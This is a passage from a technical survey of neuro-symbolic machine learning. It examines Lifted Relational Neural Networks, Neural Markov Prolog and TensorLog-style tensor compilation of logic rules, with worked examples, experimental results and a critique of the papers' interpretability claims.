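Taking the maximum can leave some rules untrained. A small change in cheyenne's value has no effect on foal(star), because aida's value is larger, so the slope through cheyenne's grounding is zero. If different rules had produced the two horse values, training on star's record would change only the rule behind aida's value. When g∨ is also a maximum, the sibling rule gets no correction from star either. A rule that starts with a low weight may therefore never produce the largest value and never change, even if it could have been useful. Šourek and colleagues warn that this can lead to poor solutions, and they restart training from new random weights, which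 helps only partly. With the average, each of m groundings receives 1/m of the slope, so all of them take part in training.

### Cycles and negation

As in KBANN, the rule that friends of smokers smoke creates a cycle, so a single forward pass could not compute both smokes(anna) and smokes(bob). In 2015, Šourek and colleagues excluded such cases by requiring an ordering of the predicates in which each rule's head comes before the predicates in its body. This forbids any rule with the same predicate in both its head and its body.

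The 2018 version requires only that the finished network contain no cycle. The rule

```
path(X,Z) :- edge(X,Y), path(Y,Z).
```

has *path* on both sides, but if the edges never lead back to their starting point, every ground *path* atom depends only on atoms further along. When cycles remain, the result is a recurrent network, which is harder to train. For the smokers, the user can write separate predicates for successive rounds:

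```
smokes1(X) :- friend(X,Y), smokes0(Y).
smokes2(X) :- friend(X,Y), smokes1(Y).
```

Here *smokes0* holds what the data record, and influence spreads along at most two friendships. Graph neural networks work in a similar way.

Negation needs a restriction of its own. In logic programming, "not p" usually means that p cannot be derived, as in this rule about birds:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not antarctic(X).
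```

Some combinations of rules with negation have no single answer. The rules "a :- not b" and "b :- not a" allow either a or b to be true, so they do not determine which units to build. Šourek and colleagues therefore accept negation only in stratified programs, whose rules can be sorted into layers so that all the rules defining a predicate are in an earlier layer than any rule that negates it.

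Each negated ground atom also gets a negation unit, which typically outputs 1 − x, where x is the atom's value and is 0 if the atom cannot be derived. If tweety is a bird and nothing implies that it lives in the Antarctic, the unit outputs 1 and the rule applies in full. If antarctic(tweety) has the value 0.3, the unit outputs 0.7 and the rule applies in part. In ordinary logic programming, a proof of antarctic(tweety) would block the rule completely.

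### Tests on 78 sets of molecules

The main experiments used 78 data sets about organic molecules. One is Mutagenesis, with 188 molecules. Four come from a toxicology competition and average 342 molecules. The other 73 come from US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tests of whether compounds slow tumour growth, and average 3,031 molecules. Because so many of the sets belong to one series, they provide less independent evidence than 78 unrelated data sets would.

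The template was deliberately generic. It had three hidden groups for atom types, two for bond types, and a rule for every combination of groups along a chain of three atoms. (Two bond groups give 108 rules, but the paper reports 243, which would fit three bond groups, as in the 2015 version.) The rules contain no chemical knowledge and predict nothing before training. The experiments therefore test how well the method learns from relational data, whereas the promoter experiments with KBANN tested the value of expert rules.

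Šourek and colleagues compared LRNNs with four established methods. kFOIL and nFOIL learn relational rules and feed them to a support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier, respectively. MLN-boost and RDN-boost build Markov logic networks and relational dependency networks by adding many small models one after another. They report that LRNNs consistently had lower cross-validated error than all four. They plot the errors for each data set but give no averages, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. Aleph, the rule learner from the CILP++ comparison, rarely did better on the NCI sets than always predicting the more common class.

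The comparison with CILP++ remains unresolved. In 2015, Šourek and colleagues could not get it to do significantly better on any data set than always predicting the most common class. They point out that its good published result on Mutagenesis used extra attributes from experts, while their own tests used only atoms and bonds. For the 2018 paper, they could not convert the data with the publicly available part of the CILP++ code.

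The networks had between 520 and 696 atom units on average. Training took a few hours on one processor for the larger data sets and a few minutes for the smaller ones. The researchers also varied the template to find out which parts contributed to the accuracy:

- **Chain length.** A template that considers atoms one at a time already achieved most of the accuracy. Chains of two atoms improved on it, and chains of three brought a further gain that was small but statistically significant (p = 0.002).
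- **Looser bonds.** Letting two atoms count as bonded, with a separately learned weight, when they share a neighbour gave another small gain (p = 0.008).
- **Electric charge.** Groups based on the partial charge of each atom did worse than groups based on atom type. Using both was no better than using atom type alone.

The atom types in these data distinguish many kinds of carbon by their surroundings, so the labels already contain some of the relational information. This makes the strong result for single atoms less surprising. The researchers suggest a similar reason for the result with charges.

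### Learning the rules as well

In these experiments, people wrote the template. Šourek, Svatoš and colleagues (2017), in *Stacked Structure Learning for Lifted Relational Neural Networks*, let a program find the rules too. It begins with a layer of hidden groups like *gr1* and *gr2*, then repeats four steps:

1. Keep the weights of all rules for hidden predicates fixed, and search for a new rule that predicts the target, within limits on its length and number of variables.
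2. Score each candidate by adding it to the template and retraining only the rules for the target. This amounts to logistic regression and is much cheaper than training the whole network.
3. Add the best rule, together with new hidden predicates made from its body.
4. Retrain all weights.

Suppose the search finds the first of these rules. The program then also adds the others:

```
toxic    :- bond(A,B), gr1(A), gr2(B).
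new1(A)  :- bond(A,B), gr1(A), gr2(B).
new1(B)  :- bond(A,B), gr1(A), gr2(B).
```

It does the same for *new2*, *new3* and so on, each with its own weights. The predicate *new1* applies to atoms at either end of such a bond, and its two weights determine how much each end counts. Later rules can use *new1* in their bodies, so the template gains a layer each time a round builds on the newest predicates.

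On 72 of the NCI data sets, the learned templates had lower error than kFOIL and nFOIL. They did slightly worse than the largest handwritten template, which used chains of three atoms, but were often more compact. Grouping the atom types in advance with an unsupervised method was meant to help the search, but it consistently made predictions worse.

The automation makes the template harder for a human reader to understand. A person who writes a template at least knows why each hidden predicate is there. The program invents predicates in layers, so to understand one of them, a reader needs the rules and weights of all the layers below it.

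### Graph neural networks in a few rules

In the original LRNNs, a weight applies to a whole rule and is a single number. Sourek and colleagues later allowed weights on individual conditions as well, and let both weights and values be vectors or matrices. With these additions, they could write many standard neural networks as templates. A convolutional filter over three neighbouring pixels, for example, becomes one rule with three weights in its body:

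```
h :- wl : f(A), wm : f(B), wr : f(C), next(A,B), next(B,C).
```

Each position of the filter is one grounding, and the aggregation unit combines the results from different positions, as a pooling layer does.

Graph neural networks are even simpler to write because their input is already relational. This is a graph convolutional network (GCN) with two layers and one prediction for the whole graph:

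```
W1 :: h1(V) :- h0(U), edge(V,U).
W2 :: h2(V) :- h1(U), edge(V,U).
W3 :: q     :- h2(V).
```

The vector h0(U) describes node U in the data. For a given node V, the first rule has one grounding per neighbour. The aggregation unit averages over the neighbours, and the matrix W1 transforms the result. The second rule repeats this with a new matrix, so information from two steps away reaches V. The last rule averages over all nodes.

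In these rules, a node's own vector does not contribute to its new one unless the graph has an edge from the node to itself. GraphSAGE, another common design, solves this with a separate weight matrix for the node itself, which takes one more rule per layer:

```
Wa :: h1(V) :- h0(U), edge(V,U).
Wb :: h1(V) :- h0(V).
```

GraphSAGE also replaces the average with a maximum. A third design, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), uses a sum, which reflects how many neighbours a node has, unlike an average or a maximum. Other changes to the rules are just as short. For example, a rule with the body edge(U,V), edge(V,W), edge(W,U) creates units for triangles, which a standard graph network does not represent. Attention and gating, however, are awkward to express in the rule language.

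Sourek and colleagues checked that their versions behave like the usual ones by training all three designs in their own system and in two specialised libraries, PyTorch Geometric and Deep Graph Library. The training errors differed no more between their system and the libraries than between the two libraries. They also measured the time for one pass through about 3,000 molecules:

| Design | LRNN (s) | PyTorch Geometric (s) | Deep Graph Library (s) | LRNN start-up (s) |
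|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.25 | 3.24 | 23.25 | 35.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.34 | 3.83 | 24.23 | 35.4 |
| GIN | 1.41 | 11.19 | 52.04 | 75.3 |

The start-up time covers the logical derivation and the construction of the networks. For the GCN, faster training makes up for this time after about twelve passes. The test favoured LRNNs in one respect, because all systems handled one molecule at a time, while the libraries are designed to process many at once. When the researchers let them do so, PyTorch Geometric became much faster but was still slower than the LRNN system on the small networks. It became the faster of the two once they made the weight matrices ten times larger in each dimension.

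On ten of the NCI data sets, the more complex templates fitted the training data better, but no template was consistently more accurate on test molecules, and the simple GCN often beat GIN. The LRNN template from 2015, which has a single layer of learned atom and bond groups, was generally about as accurate as the others.

These templates show that writing a network as rules does little to guarantee interpretability. The GCN template is three lines long, and it is easy to see how information flows through it. But *h1* and *h2* are names for vectors of learned numbers, and a unit called h1(anna) is no easier to understand than the same unit in an ordinary graph network. Sourek and colleagues compare a template to a neural architecture, which need not contain any knowledge about the problem. Any transparency in an LRNN must come from the particular predicates in its rules.

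### Rules about learning in school

*Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mixes both kinds of predicate. It uses PyNeuraLogic, a Python version of the LRNN system, to predict whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly. The data contain 21,471 answers by 167 sixth-grade pupils on an Estonian mathematics platform, covering 1,058 quizzes and 13 skills.

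Most of the template describes a standard recurrent network, which updates a vector for the pupil after every answer. The rule for this vector is recursive, but each vector depends only on earlier steps, so the finished network has no cycle. The template also has added rules about teaching. Two correct answers in a row on the same skill or quiz make *mastered* true, and three wrong answers make *not_mastered* true. Both predicates feed into the prediction with learned weights. Another rule, *avg_embed*, averages the pupil's earlier attempts at the same skill or quiz.

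The comparison included the same template without the added rules and an ordinary recurrent network written in PyTorch. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data used | Answers per pupil | With added rules | Without them | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
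| 10% | up to 10 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 10% | up to 475 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100% | up to 10 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 100% | up to 475 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The added rules also made the predictions follow the answers more closely. On the longest sequences, 36% of changes in the prediction went against the pupil's answer, compared with 44% for each of the other two models. But the predictions also changed more from one answer to the next.

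These gains are large, although the test set contains only 30 pupils, and they may not come from knowledge about teaching. The paper lists *avg_embed* among the symbolic rules, so the version without rules seems to lack it too. This rule contains no theory of mastery, yet it had the highest average activation and occurred most often, 284 times compared with 219 for *mastered* and 49 for *not_mastered*. A test with *avg_embed* alone would show whether the gains depend on the other two rules.

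Hooshyar and colleagues also present the network as interpretable by design, because its graph shows how each prediction comes about. Their printed graph is from a simplified model, with one number in place of each 16-number vector, one recurrent layer instead of two, and mastery rules that apply after a single answer. To explain individual predictions of the full model, they multiply each input by its gradient, a method that works equally well on an ordinary neural network. The names do make it possible to measure how strongly *mastered* and *not_mastered* affect the predictions, which an ordinary network would not allow. But the published figures are absolute values, so they do not show whether *not_mastered* actually lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer.

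## Neural Markov Prolog and rules of two literals

In an LRNN, a rule determines which units exist and also combines its conditions in an AND unit. Neural Markov Prolog (NMP), which Thomson and Page proposed in December 2023, separates these two tasks. A *deterministic* part, written in ordinary Prolog, describes the domain, such as who is friends with whom or which pixels are adjacent. An *interpreted* part then creates the connections, and each of its lines links just two literals, one for each end of a connection.

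*NeuralLog* (2021) had already used a logic language to describe neural network structure, with multiplication for AND and addition for OR. In NMP, Markov logic defines what a program means.

### The smokers program

The main example imagines a database of friendships in which some people's smoking status is missing. This is the deterministic part:

```
participant(anna).
participant(bob).
smokes(anna).
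friend(anna,bob).
friend(X,Y) :- friend(Y,X).
```

The interpreted part has two lines:

```
smokes(X) :- smoking_friend(X,Y), friend(X,Y), smokes(Y).
cancer(X) :- smokes(X), participant(X).
```

In an interpreted line, only the head and the first atom after ":-" become units. Prolog runs the rest of the line as a query against the deterministic part. Each answer creates one connection, from the body unit to the head unit.

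The query in the first line finds each person X who has a friend Y recorded as a smoker. Anna is the only recorded smoker. The database lists friend(anna,bob), and the rule that friendship is mutual adds friend(bob,anna), so the single answer is X = bob, Y = anna. The query in the second line has two answers, one for each participant.

| Line | From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smoking_friend(bob,anna) | smokes(bob) | u |
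| 2 | smokes(anna) | cancer(anna) | w |
| 2 | smokes(bob) | cancer(bob) | w |

The network has three connections and two weights. The compiler also gives units a bias. In an earlier notation, closer to Markov logic, the programmer wrote the weights explicitly and added a single-atom line for each kind of bias.

Here, smokes(anna) is both a fact in the deterministic part, where it helps select connections, and a unit in the interpreted part, where it holds a number. Prolog answers the queries before the network computes anything. Suppose carol is a friend of bob, whose smoking status is missing. The query finds no recorded smoker among carol's friends, so nothing connects bob to smokes(carol), even if the network gives bob a 90% chance of smoking. In Markov logic, a probable smoker would affect his friends' probabilities of smoking.

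This program does not define the predicate *smoking_friend*. The name fits because the query happens to select the pairs that the name describes, and the network would be the same if the unit were called *p17*.

The mutual friendship rule would also make standard Prolog run forever. Prolog works backwards from a query, so it would keep swapping X and Y and finding the same friendships again. LRNNs avoid this because they build up conclusions from the facts and stop when nothing new appears. Some Prolog systems can also avoid it by storing answers they have already found.

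### A rule that stands for a conjunction

In NMP, the second interpreted line stands for a weighted conjunction, "X smokes and X has cancer", although it looks like the implication "if X smokes, X has cancer". Thomson and Page keep the sign ":-" only to show the direction of the connection.

The conjunction follows from how a neural network sums its inputs. An input x with weight w contributes wx to the sum z, so it contributes nothing when x is 0. In the corresponding Markov network, each connection has one feature, which equals 1 only if the units at both ends are 1. An implication would not match this, because it is also true whenever its condition is false.

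The two readings give different distributions even for one person and one rule. The conjunction holds in only one of the four worlds. With a weight of 1.5, that world gets exp(1.5) = 4.48 and the others get 1 each, so Z = 3 + 4.48 = 7.48.

| smokes(anna) | cancer(anna) | Probability, implication | Probability, conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0.310 | 0.134 |
| false | true | 0.310 | 0.134 |
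| true | true | 0.310 | 0.599 |
| true | false | 0.069 | 0.134 |

Adding up the relevant worlds gives the following probabilities:

| Probability | Implication | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, given that anna smokes | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Cancer, given that she does not | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Anna smokes | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Anna smokes, given that she has cancer | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Anna smokes, given that she does not have cancer | 0.18 | 0.50 |

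The unit for cancer(anna) computes the first two rows, so the choice makes no difference if the data record whether she smokes. The choice does affect the other rows. Under the implication, the probability that anna smokes is 0.38, and it rises to 0.50 with a diagnosis of cancer and falls to 0.18 with good health. Under the conjunction, it is 0.73, and it rises to 0.82 with a diagnosis and falls to 0.50 with good health.

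A bias can convert one reading into the other. Let s and c be 1 if anna smokes and has cancer, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The implication is true when 1 − s + sc equals 1, so its contribution to the exponent is

w(1 − s + sc) = w − ws + w·sc

The constant w cancels when we divide by Z, leaving the conjunction with weight w and the single atom smokes(anna) with weight −w. The conjunction plus a bias of −1.5 on smoking therefore gives exactly the same probabilities as the implication. NMP has such biases, so using the conjunction does not restrict what a rule about two atoms can express. It does change what the weights mean, and anyone used to Prolog could easily misread them.

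The conjunction is also symmetric, so the line "smokes(X) :- cancer(X)" would define the same distribution as "cancer(X) :- smokes(X)", but the connection in the network would run the other way.

For bob, whose smoking status is unknown, the readings differ more. Suppose the friendship line has weight 1.1, the cancer line has weight 1.5 and all biases are 0. With implications, bob smokes with probability 0.65, as in the earlier calculation, because the cancer rule makes smoking less likely. With conjunctions, the cancer line makes smoking more likely, and the probability is 0.89. The forward pass gives σ(1.1) = 0.75, since a unit's value does not depend on the units that come after it. Thomson and Page acknowledge that the network only approximates this Markov network, and they obtain an exact match with an infinite, tree-shaped one.

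### Queries, untethered variables and options

The final syntax of an interpreted line is:

```
head(X1,...,Xn) :- body(Y1,...,Ym),
    PROLOG QUERY,
    +[OPTIONS].
```

The query can be any Prolog condition, but it must be either true or false. In NMP, a friendship can therefore only determine whether a connection exists, whereas an LRNN can give a doubtful friendship the value 0.5 and pass that value to the rule unit.

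By default, all connections from one line share a weight. To prevent this, the programmer marks variables as *untethered*, and each combination of their values then gets its own weight. Thomson and Page use this to write an ordinary fully connected network in three lines equivalent to these:

```
hidden1(J) :- input(I), between(1,2,I), between(1,2,J),
    +[untethered: I,J].
hidden2(K) :- hidden1(J), between(1,2,J), between(1,2,K),
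    +[untethered: J,K].
output(1)  :- hidden2(K), between(1,2,K), +[untethered: K].
```

The condition between(1,2,J) makes J range over 1 and 2. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. The lines create 4, 4 and 2 connections, each with its own weight, for ten weights in total. Without the untethered variables, there would be only three weights, and both units in a hidden layer would receive the same weighted sum. This program has no deterministic part because a fully connected network encodes no assumptions about its domain.

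In Markov logic, untethered variables are a shorthand. The first line stands for four formulas, one for each pair of values, which a programmer could write out by hand.

The choice of untethered variables determines how general the learned weights are. If X were untethered in the cancer line, every person would have a separate weight, which is the problem KBANN had with propositional rules. A programmer can also choose something in between:

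```
cancer(X) :- smokes(X), age_group(X,G), +[untethered: G].
```

This version has one weight per age group, shared by everyone in the group. The variable G occurs only in the query, so the network has no unit for a person's age group. The age group instead determines which weight the connection uses.

The options also cover features of neural networks that have no counterpart in the logic. One is the activation function, which is the sigmoid by default, though most modern networks use ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Others are dropout, which switches off random units during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's values using their mean and spread over a batch of examples. Thomson and Page concede that the theory connecting these features to Markov logic is incomplete. NMP's syntax can represent all neural networks, as they claim, but their argument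 that a program defines a probability distribution covers only networks of sigmoid units.

### A convolution on a 10 by 10 grid

The program that Thomson and Page give for a convolutional network shows how much a query can contribute. In an equivalent version, the deterministic part defines the pixels and their relative positions:

```
pixel(R,C) :- between(1,10,R), between(1,10,C).
relpos(R,C,R2,C2,DR,DC) :- pixel(R,C), pixel(R2,C2),
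    DR is R2-R, DC is C2-C,
    between(-1,1,DR), between(-1,1,DC).
```

The second rule holds if the pixel (R2,C2) lies DR rows and DC columns away from (R,C), with at most one step in each direction. A single interpreted line creates the layer:

```
hidden(R,C,K) :- input(R2,C2),
    relpos(R,C,R2,C2,DR,DC), between(1,1,K),
    +[untethered: DR,DC,K, activation: relu].
```

There is one hidden unit for each combination of pixel (R,C) and filter K, and K is always 1 here. Because DR and DC are untethered, each of the nine relative positions has its own weight. These nine weights are the same everywhere in the image because R and C are tethered.

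A unit in the middle of the grid has nine inputs. The unit at the corner (1,1) has only four, from the pixels (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), because *relpos* accepts only pixels inside the grid. The number of connections per weight therefore depends on the relative position:

| Relative position | Weights | Connections per weight | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pixel | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| One step along a row or column | 4 | 90 | 360 |
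| One step diagonally | 4 | 81 | 324 |
| Total | 9 | | 784 |

Counting along one dimension gives the total more quickly. Each of the ten positions pairs with itself, nine pair with a neighbour on the left, and nine pair with a neighbour on the right, which makes 28 pairs. Two dimensions therefore give 28² = 784 connections. A fully connected layer between 100 inputs and 100 hidden units would have 10,000 connections, each with its own weight. With eight filters instead of one, the convolutional layer would have 72 weights and 6,272 connections.

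Small changes to the untethered list produce quite different networks. Adding R and C gives each of the 784 connections its own weight, so the network has to learn to recognise a stroke separately at every position. Removing DR and DC makes all nine positions share a weight, so each unit can respond only to the total brightness around its pixel.

The program is easy to modify and, with some practice, easy to read. But its most important assumption, that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, is only implied by the absence of R and C from a list, so a reader who doesn't know the default could miss it. The network also uses ReLU, which puts it outside the part of the language that Markov logic explains.

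### Sequences and graphs

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. The example has ten time steps with three input values each:

```
timestep(T) :- between(1,10,T).
rnn_in(T,I) :- timestep(T), between(1,3,I).
```

```
hidden(T) :- input(T,I), rnn_in(T,I), +[untethered: I].
hidden(Y) :- hidden(X), timestep(X), timestep(Y), Y is X+1.
```

The first interpreted line creates 30 connections with three weights, one for each input value. The second connects each hidden unit to the next, which adds nine connections and one weight. The assumptions are that the data have an order, that only the previous step has a direct influence, and that this influence is equally strong at every step. *Hidden* occurs on both sides of the last line, but there is no cycle because time only moves forward.

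If the data were daily and had a weekly pattern, a programmer could add a further line:

```
hidden(Y) :- hidden(X), timestep(X), timestep(Y), Y is X+7.
```

This adds three connections, from steps 1, 2 and 3 to steps 8, 9 and 10, which share one new weight. The change is short and its purpose is obvious, which supports the case for NMP as a design tool.

Mistakes can be hard to notice even in short programs. When Thomson and Page list the weights of the recurrent network, they write the last line as "hidden(X) :- hidden(Y)" but keep the condition "Y is X+1". Each unit would then take its input from the next time step instead of the previous one. The error appears in both the 2023 paper and a revised version, but it does not affect their argument. A compiler would not catch it, because the swapped line is still a valid program.

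The last example is a graph neural network for four nodes in a ring:

```
node(a). node(b). node(c). node(d).
edge(a,b). edge(b,c). edge(c,d). edge(d,a).
neighbor(X,Y) :- node(X), node(Y),
    (edge(X,Y) ; edge(Y,X)).
```

```
hidden(Y) :- input(X), node(X), node(Y),
    (X == Y ; neighbor(X,Y)).
```

The semicolon means "or". Each node has two neighbours and also counts as an input to itself, so there are 12 connections, all with the same weight w. With a bias b₀, the unit for node a computes

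σ(b₀ + w(input(a) + input(b) + input(d)))

The program assumes that a node depends directly only on itself and its neighbours, and that the direction of an edge does not matter. It also assumes that a node's own value counts exactly as much as a neighbour's, which is harder to spot and less plausible. Splitting the line in two, one for X == Y and one for neighbours, would create a second weight. Thomson and Page suggest adding rules for the edges or untethered variables when a problem needs more weights. But if X and Y were untethered, all 12 weights would be specific to these nodes, and the trained network would be useless for another graph.

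In practice, graph networks describe each node with a vector. An NMP unit holds a single number, so a vector needs an extra argument:

```
hidden(Y,J) :- input(X,I), node(X), node(Y),
    between(1,16,I), between(1,16,J),
    (X == Y ; neighbor(X,Y)), +[untethered: I,J].
```

The 256 combinations of I and J correspond to one 16 by 16 matrix, which Sourek and colleagues would write as a single weight.

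How several groundings of a rule combine is clearer in NMP than in an LRNN template, because all of them feed directly into the head unit, which adds them up. If the friendship line has weight 1.1 and bias 0, bob's chance of smoking is 0.75 with one smoking friend and 0.96 with three. The drawback is that non-smoking friends don't count, and with a positive weight anyone who knows enough smokers will almost certainly be classified as a smoker.

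### When an assumption is false

Thomson and Page warn that wrong logical assumptions will make the network's structure wrong, which could hurt its performance. In the smokers program, for example, the only friendship connection depends on friend(bob,anna), which is not in the database and follows only from the rule that friendship is mutual. If the data actually record whom each person admires, nothing suggests that anna influences bob. Without the rule, smokes(bob) would have no input.

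Training can repair some of these errors. If a connection is useless for everyone, its shared weight can fall to zero, but if it matters only for some people, training can only find a compromise value. Training cannot repair a missing connection, because there is no weight to adjust. Suppose living with a smoker also causes cancer. The unit cancer(bob) has no input from other people in the household, so the network cannot learn this from any amount of data. KBANN reduces this risk by adding links with weights near zero between neighbouring layers. An NMP programmer would have to add such links, for instance with a second line whose query covers everyone in the same household.

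An NMP program at least makes its assumptions easy to find. Someone who suspects that friendship is not mutual can find the relevant line, delete it and recompile the network. In ordinary code for a graph network, the same assumption might be in a step that prepares the data, far from the definition of the layers.

### Claims about transparency

Thomson and Page begin their 2023 paper with the problem of understanding neural networks and offer NMP as a tool for designing architectures and describing them precisely. They conclude that NMP helps people write and "better interpret neural network designs". They expect it to make the similarities between architectures visible and to speed up testing of unusual ones. They also suggest compiling biological databases into networks automatically.

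The example programs are good evidence that NMP can describe several common architectures briefly and in one notation. The recurrent, convolutional and graph programs differ mainly in their queries, which refer to the previous step, the surrounding pixels and the neighbouring nodes respectively. But the programs describe only a network's design before training and do not contain the trained weights.

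The paper also makes the stronger claim that the meaning of any NMP representation is a joint probability distribution "with no black-box components". It contrasts NMP with systems that attach a neural network to a logical program as a black box. The claim concerns mathematical definition. In the fully connected example, the distribution covers atoms such as hidden1(2), which stand for nothing in particular. A reader could know the probability of every combination of their values and still not understand why the network gives a certain answer. The hidden layers are therefore still black boxes if the term means components whose workings people cannot interpret.

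Thomson and Page describe no method for the automatic rule discovery that might make networks "far more interpretable", and they give no example of a rule it might find.

The paper tests neither claim empirically, and it reports no accuracy measurements and no study of readers. A reader study would not be hard to design. Researchers could give programmers either an NMP program or equivalent code in a standard library, then ask which inputs affect a certain unit or what would happen if one assumption changed.

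In 2024, Thomson and Page submitted a revised version to the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*. The new abstract no longer mentions the problem of understanding neural networks and puts more emphasis on combining logic, probability and network design. The 2023 paper mentions an implementation that compiles programs directly to matrix operations, but the revision does not. Neither version reports an experiment or links to code.

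The revision adds a possible benefit, automatic translation between logic and neural networks in both directions. A trivial way to translate a network of sigmoid units into logic is to write each connection as a line with its own weight. The fully connected example would become ten lines such as "hidden2(1) :- hidden1(2)", plus the biases. This translation is completely faithful to the network but no easier to understand than a table of its weights.

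Connor Pryor, who signed his public review of the revision, rated the paper average and its originality limited. He asked whether any code existed for the translation in either direction, and how NMP compares with other systems that combine logic and neural networks. He also asked whether a network with 100 layers would need a separate line for each. The syntax seems to allow a shorter solution, with the layer number as an argument:

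```
hidden(M,Y) :- hidden(L,X), between(1,99,L), M is L+1,
    between(1,2,X), between(1,2,Y),
    +[untethered: L,X,Y].
```

This connects 100 hidden layers of two units each and gives every connection its own weight, 396 in total. It works like the recurrent program, except that the weights differ from one layer to the next.

Pryor's question about cycles is harder to answer. He asked what network would result from these two rules:

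```
smokes(X) :- cancer(X).
cancer(X) :- smokes(X).
```

The two rules cause no difficulty in Markov logic, because both stand for the same conjunction and their weights add up. When they are used as instructions for a neural network, each unit needs the other's output as input, so a single forward pass can't compute either one.

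## Rules as matrix and tensor operations

The compilers described so far create a separate unit or connection for every grounding they keep. Other methods store each relation as a matrix and compile each rule into a single operation on those matrices. The groundings become terms in a sum, so they automatically share the rule's weight.

### The aunt rule as a matrix product

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, explains the idea with this rule:

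```
aunt(X,Z) :- sister(X,Y), parent(Y,Z).
```

Suppose the data cover three women, three parents and three children. In the matrix S, the entry in row x and column y is 1 if x is a sister of y. In P, the entry in row y and column z is 1 if y is a parent of z.

```
S      dan  erin finn        P      gus  hana ivy
ada     1    1    0          dan     1    0    0
bea     0    0    1          erin    1    1    0
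cleo    0    0    0          finn    0    0    1
```

The matrix product SP has the entry Σ_y S[x,y] P[y,z] for each pair x and z. Each term corresponds to one grounding of the rule and equals 1 only if both conditions hold, so multiplication acts as AND. The sum counts the people y who make the body true.

```
SP     gus  hana ivy         H(SP)  gus  hana ivy
ada     2    1    0          ada     1    1    0
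bea     0    0    1          bea     0    0    1
cleo    0    0    0          cleo    0    0    0
```

Ada and gus get a 2 because ada is a half-sister of both his parents, sharing a mother with dan and a father with erin. But 2 is not a truth value, and any later rule that used aunt(ada,gus) would count her twice. The step function H fixes this by turning every positive number into 1 and leaving 0 unchanged. For each pair x and z, summing and then applying H gives an OR over three groundings, one for each possible Y.

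To make the rule trainable, we can replace the step with a sigmoid and add a weight and a bias, which gives the output σ(w × count + b). With w = 4 and b = −2, this is KBANN's OR unit applied to the groundings for each pair. Without the bias, every pair with no supporting grounding would get 0.5. All nine pairs share w, so their slopes add up. With cross-entropy loss and records that agree with the rule, the total is −0.24, so training raises w slightly. Training can also adjust the entries of S or P, which is useful when the facts are uncertain.

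### TensorLog

Cohen, Yang and Mazaitis (2020), in *TensorLog*, built a system on this principle that compiles queries into functions for standard neural network software. It starts from one individual and never multiplies two whole relations together. Their example includes these rules and weighted facts:

```
uncle(X,Y)      :- child(X,W), brother(W,Y).
status(X,tired) :- child(W,X), infant(W).

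0.99 : child(liam,eve).      0.75 : child(liam,bob).
0.99 : child(dave,eve).      0.9  : brother(eve,chip).
0.7  : infant(liam).         0.1  : infant(dave).
```

Here child(liam,eve) means liam is a child of eve. To find liam's uncles, TensorLog starts with a vector that has a 1 for liam and 0 for everyone else. Multiplying it by the *child* matrix gives 0.99 for eve and 0.75 for bob. Multiplying the result by the *brother* matrix gives 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 for chip. Bob has no recorded brother, so his 0.75 has no effect. If several rules define *uncle*, TensorLog adds their results.

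The second rule shows that TensorLog's score is a weighted count of proofs. Eve has two children who may be infants, and each provides a proof that she is tired. The weights of the proofs are 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693 and 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, and their sum is 0.792. If the facts were independent events with these probabilities, the chance that at least one proof holds would be 1 − (0.307 × 0.901) = 0.723. With enough proofs, TensorLog's score can exceed 1.

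TensorLog gets probabilities by normalising the scores over all answers to a query, which can hide how strong the evidence is. Chip is the only uncle found, so dividing by the total would give him a probability of 1 whatever his weight. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, joe has two possible fathers, each with a score of 0.5. The result is the same whether joe's paternity is uncertain or the database lists two fathers for him. They suggest passing each score through its own sigmoid instead.

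They chose proof counts for speed. Computing the probability that a fact is true across all possible databases is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems that researchers believe need exponential time in the worst case. This is so even when every predicate has one argument and every body three conditions. With proof counts, the time grows only linearly with the size of the rules and data, provided the rules meet several restrictions:

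- Predicates have one or two arguments.
- Recursion stops at a fixed depth.
- The conditions in a body do not form a loop through shared variables.

The last restriction excludes the graph network templates' triangle rule, whose body is edge(U,V), edge(V,W), edge(W,U). TensorLog keeps one vector per variable, which records a weight for each individual but not which individuals belong together. The compiler reports an error when a rule contains a loop.

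Training adjusts the weights of facts, and a user can give a rule a weight by adding a special fact to its body. Weights can't be negative, so a rule can't count as evidence against its conclusion the way the exercise rule does in an LRNN.

### Memory use

A rule with three variables, such as the aunt rule, has n³ groundings for n individuals. A full matrix has n² entries, but most are 0, and a sparse matrix stores only the others. Its size therefore depends on the number of facts. Cohen and colleagues tested TensorLog on artificial friendship networks, for which the numbers are:

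| Individuals | Facts | Entries in one full matrix | Groundings of a three-variable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5,060 | 160,000 | 64 million |
| 40,000 | 480,260 | 1.6 billion | 64 trillion |
| 2,000,000 | 24,000,260 | 4 trillion | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

The last column applies to a program that builds every grounding. LRNNs keep only the groundings that the facts support, so their networks are much smaller. They still need a unit for each of these groundings, while TensorLog needs only the facts and a few vectors.

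On the largest network, TensorLog answered about 12 queries per second one at a time and 17 per second in batches of 250. It ran on a CPU because the matrices exceeded TensorFlow's limits. GPUs helped most with training. For a navigation task on a 25 by 25 grid, they cut training time from 2,545 seconds with a basic sparse-matrix library to 5 seconds.

### NeuralLog and the recognisable program

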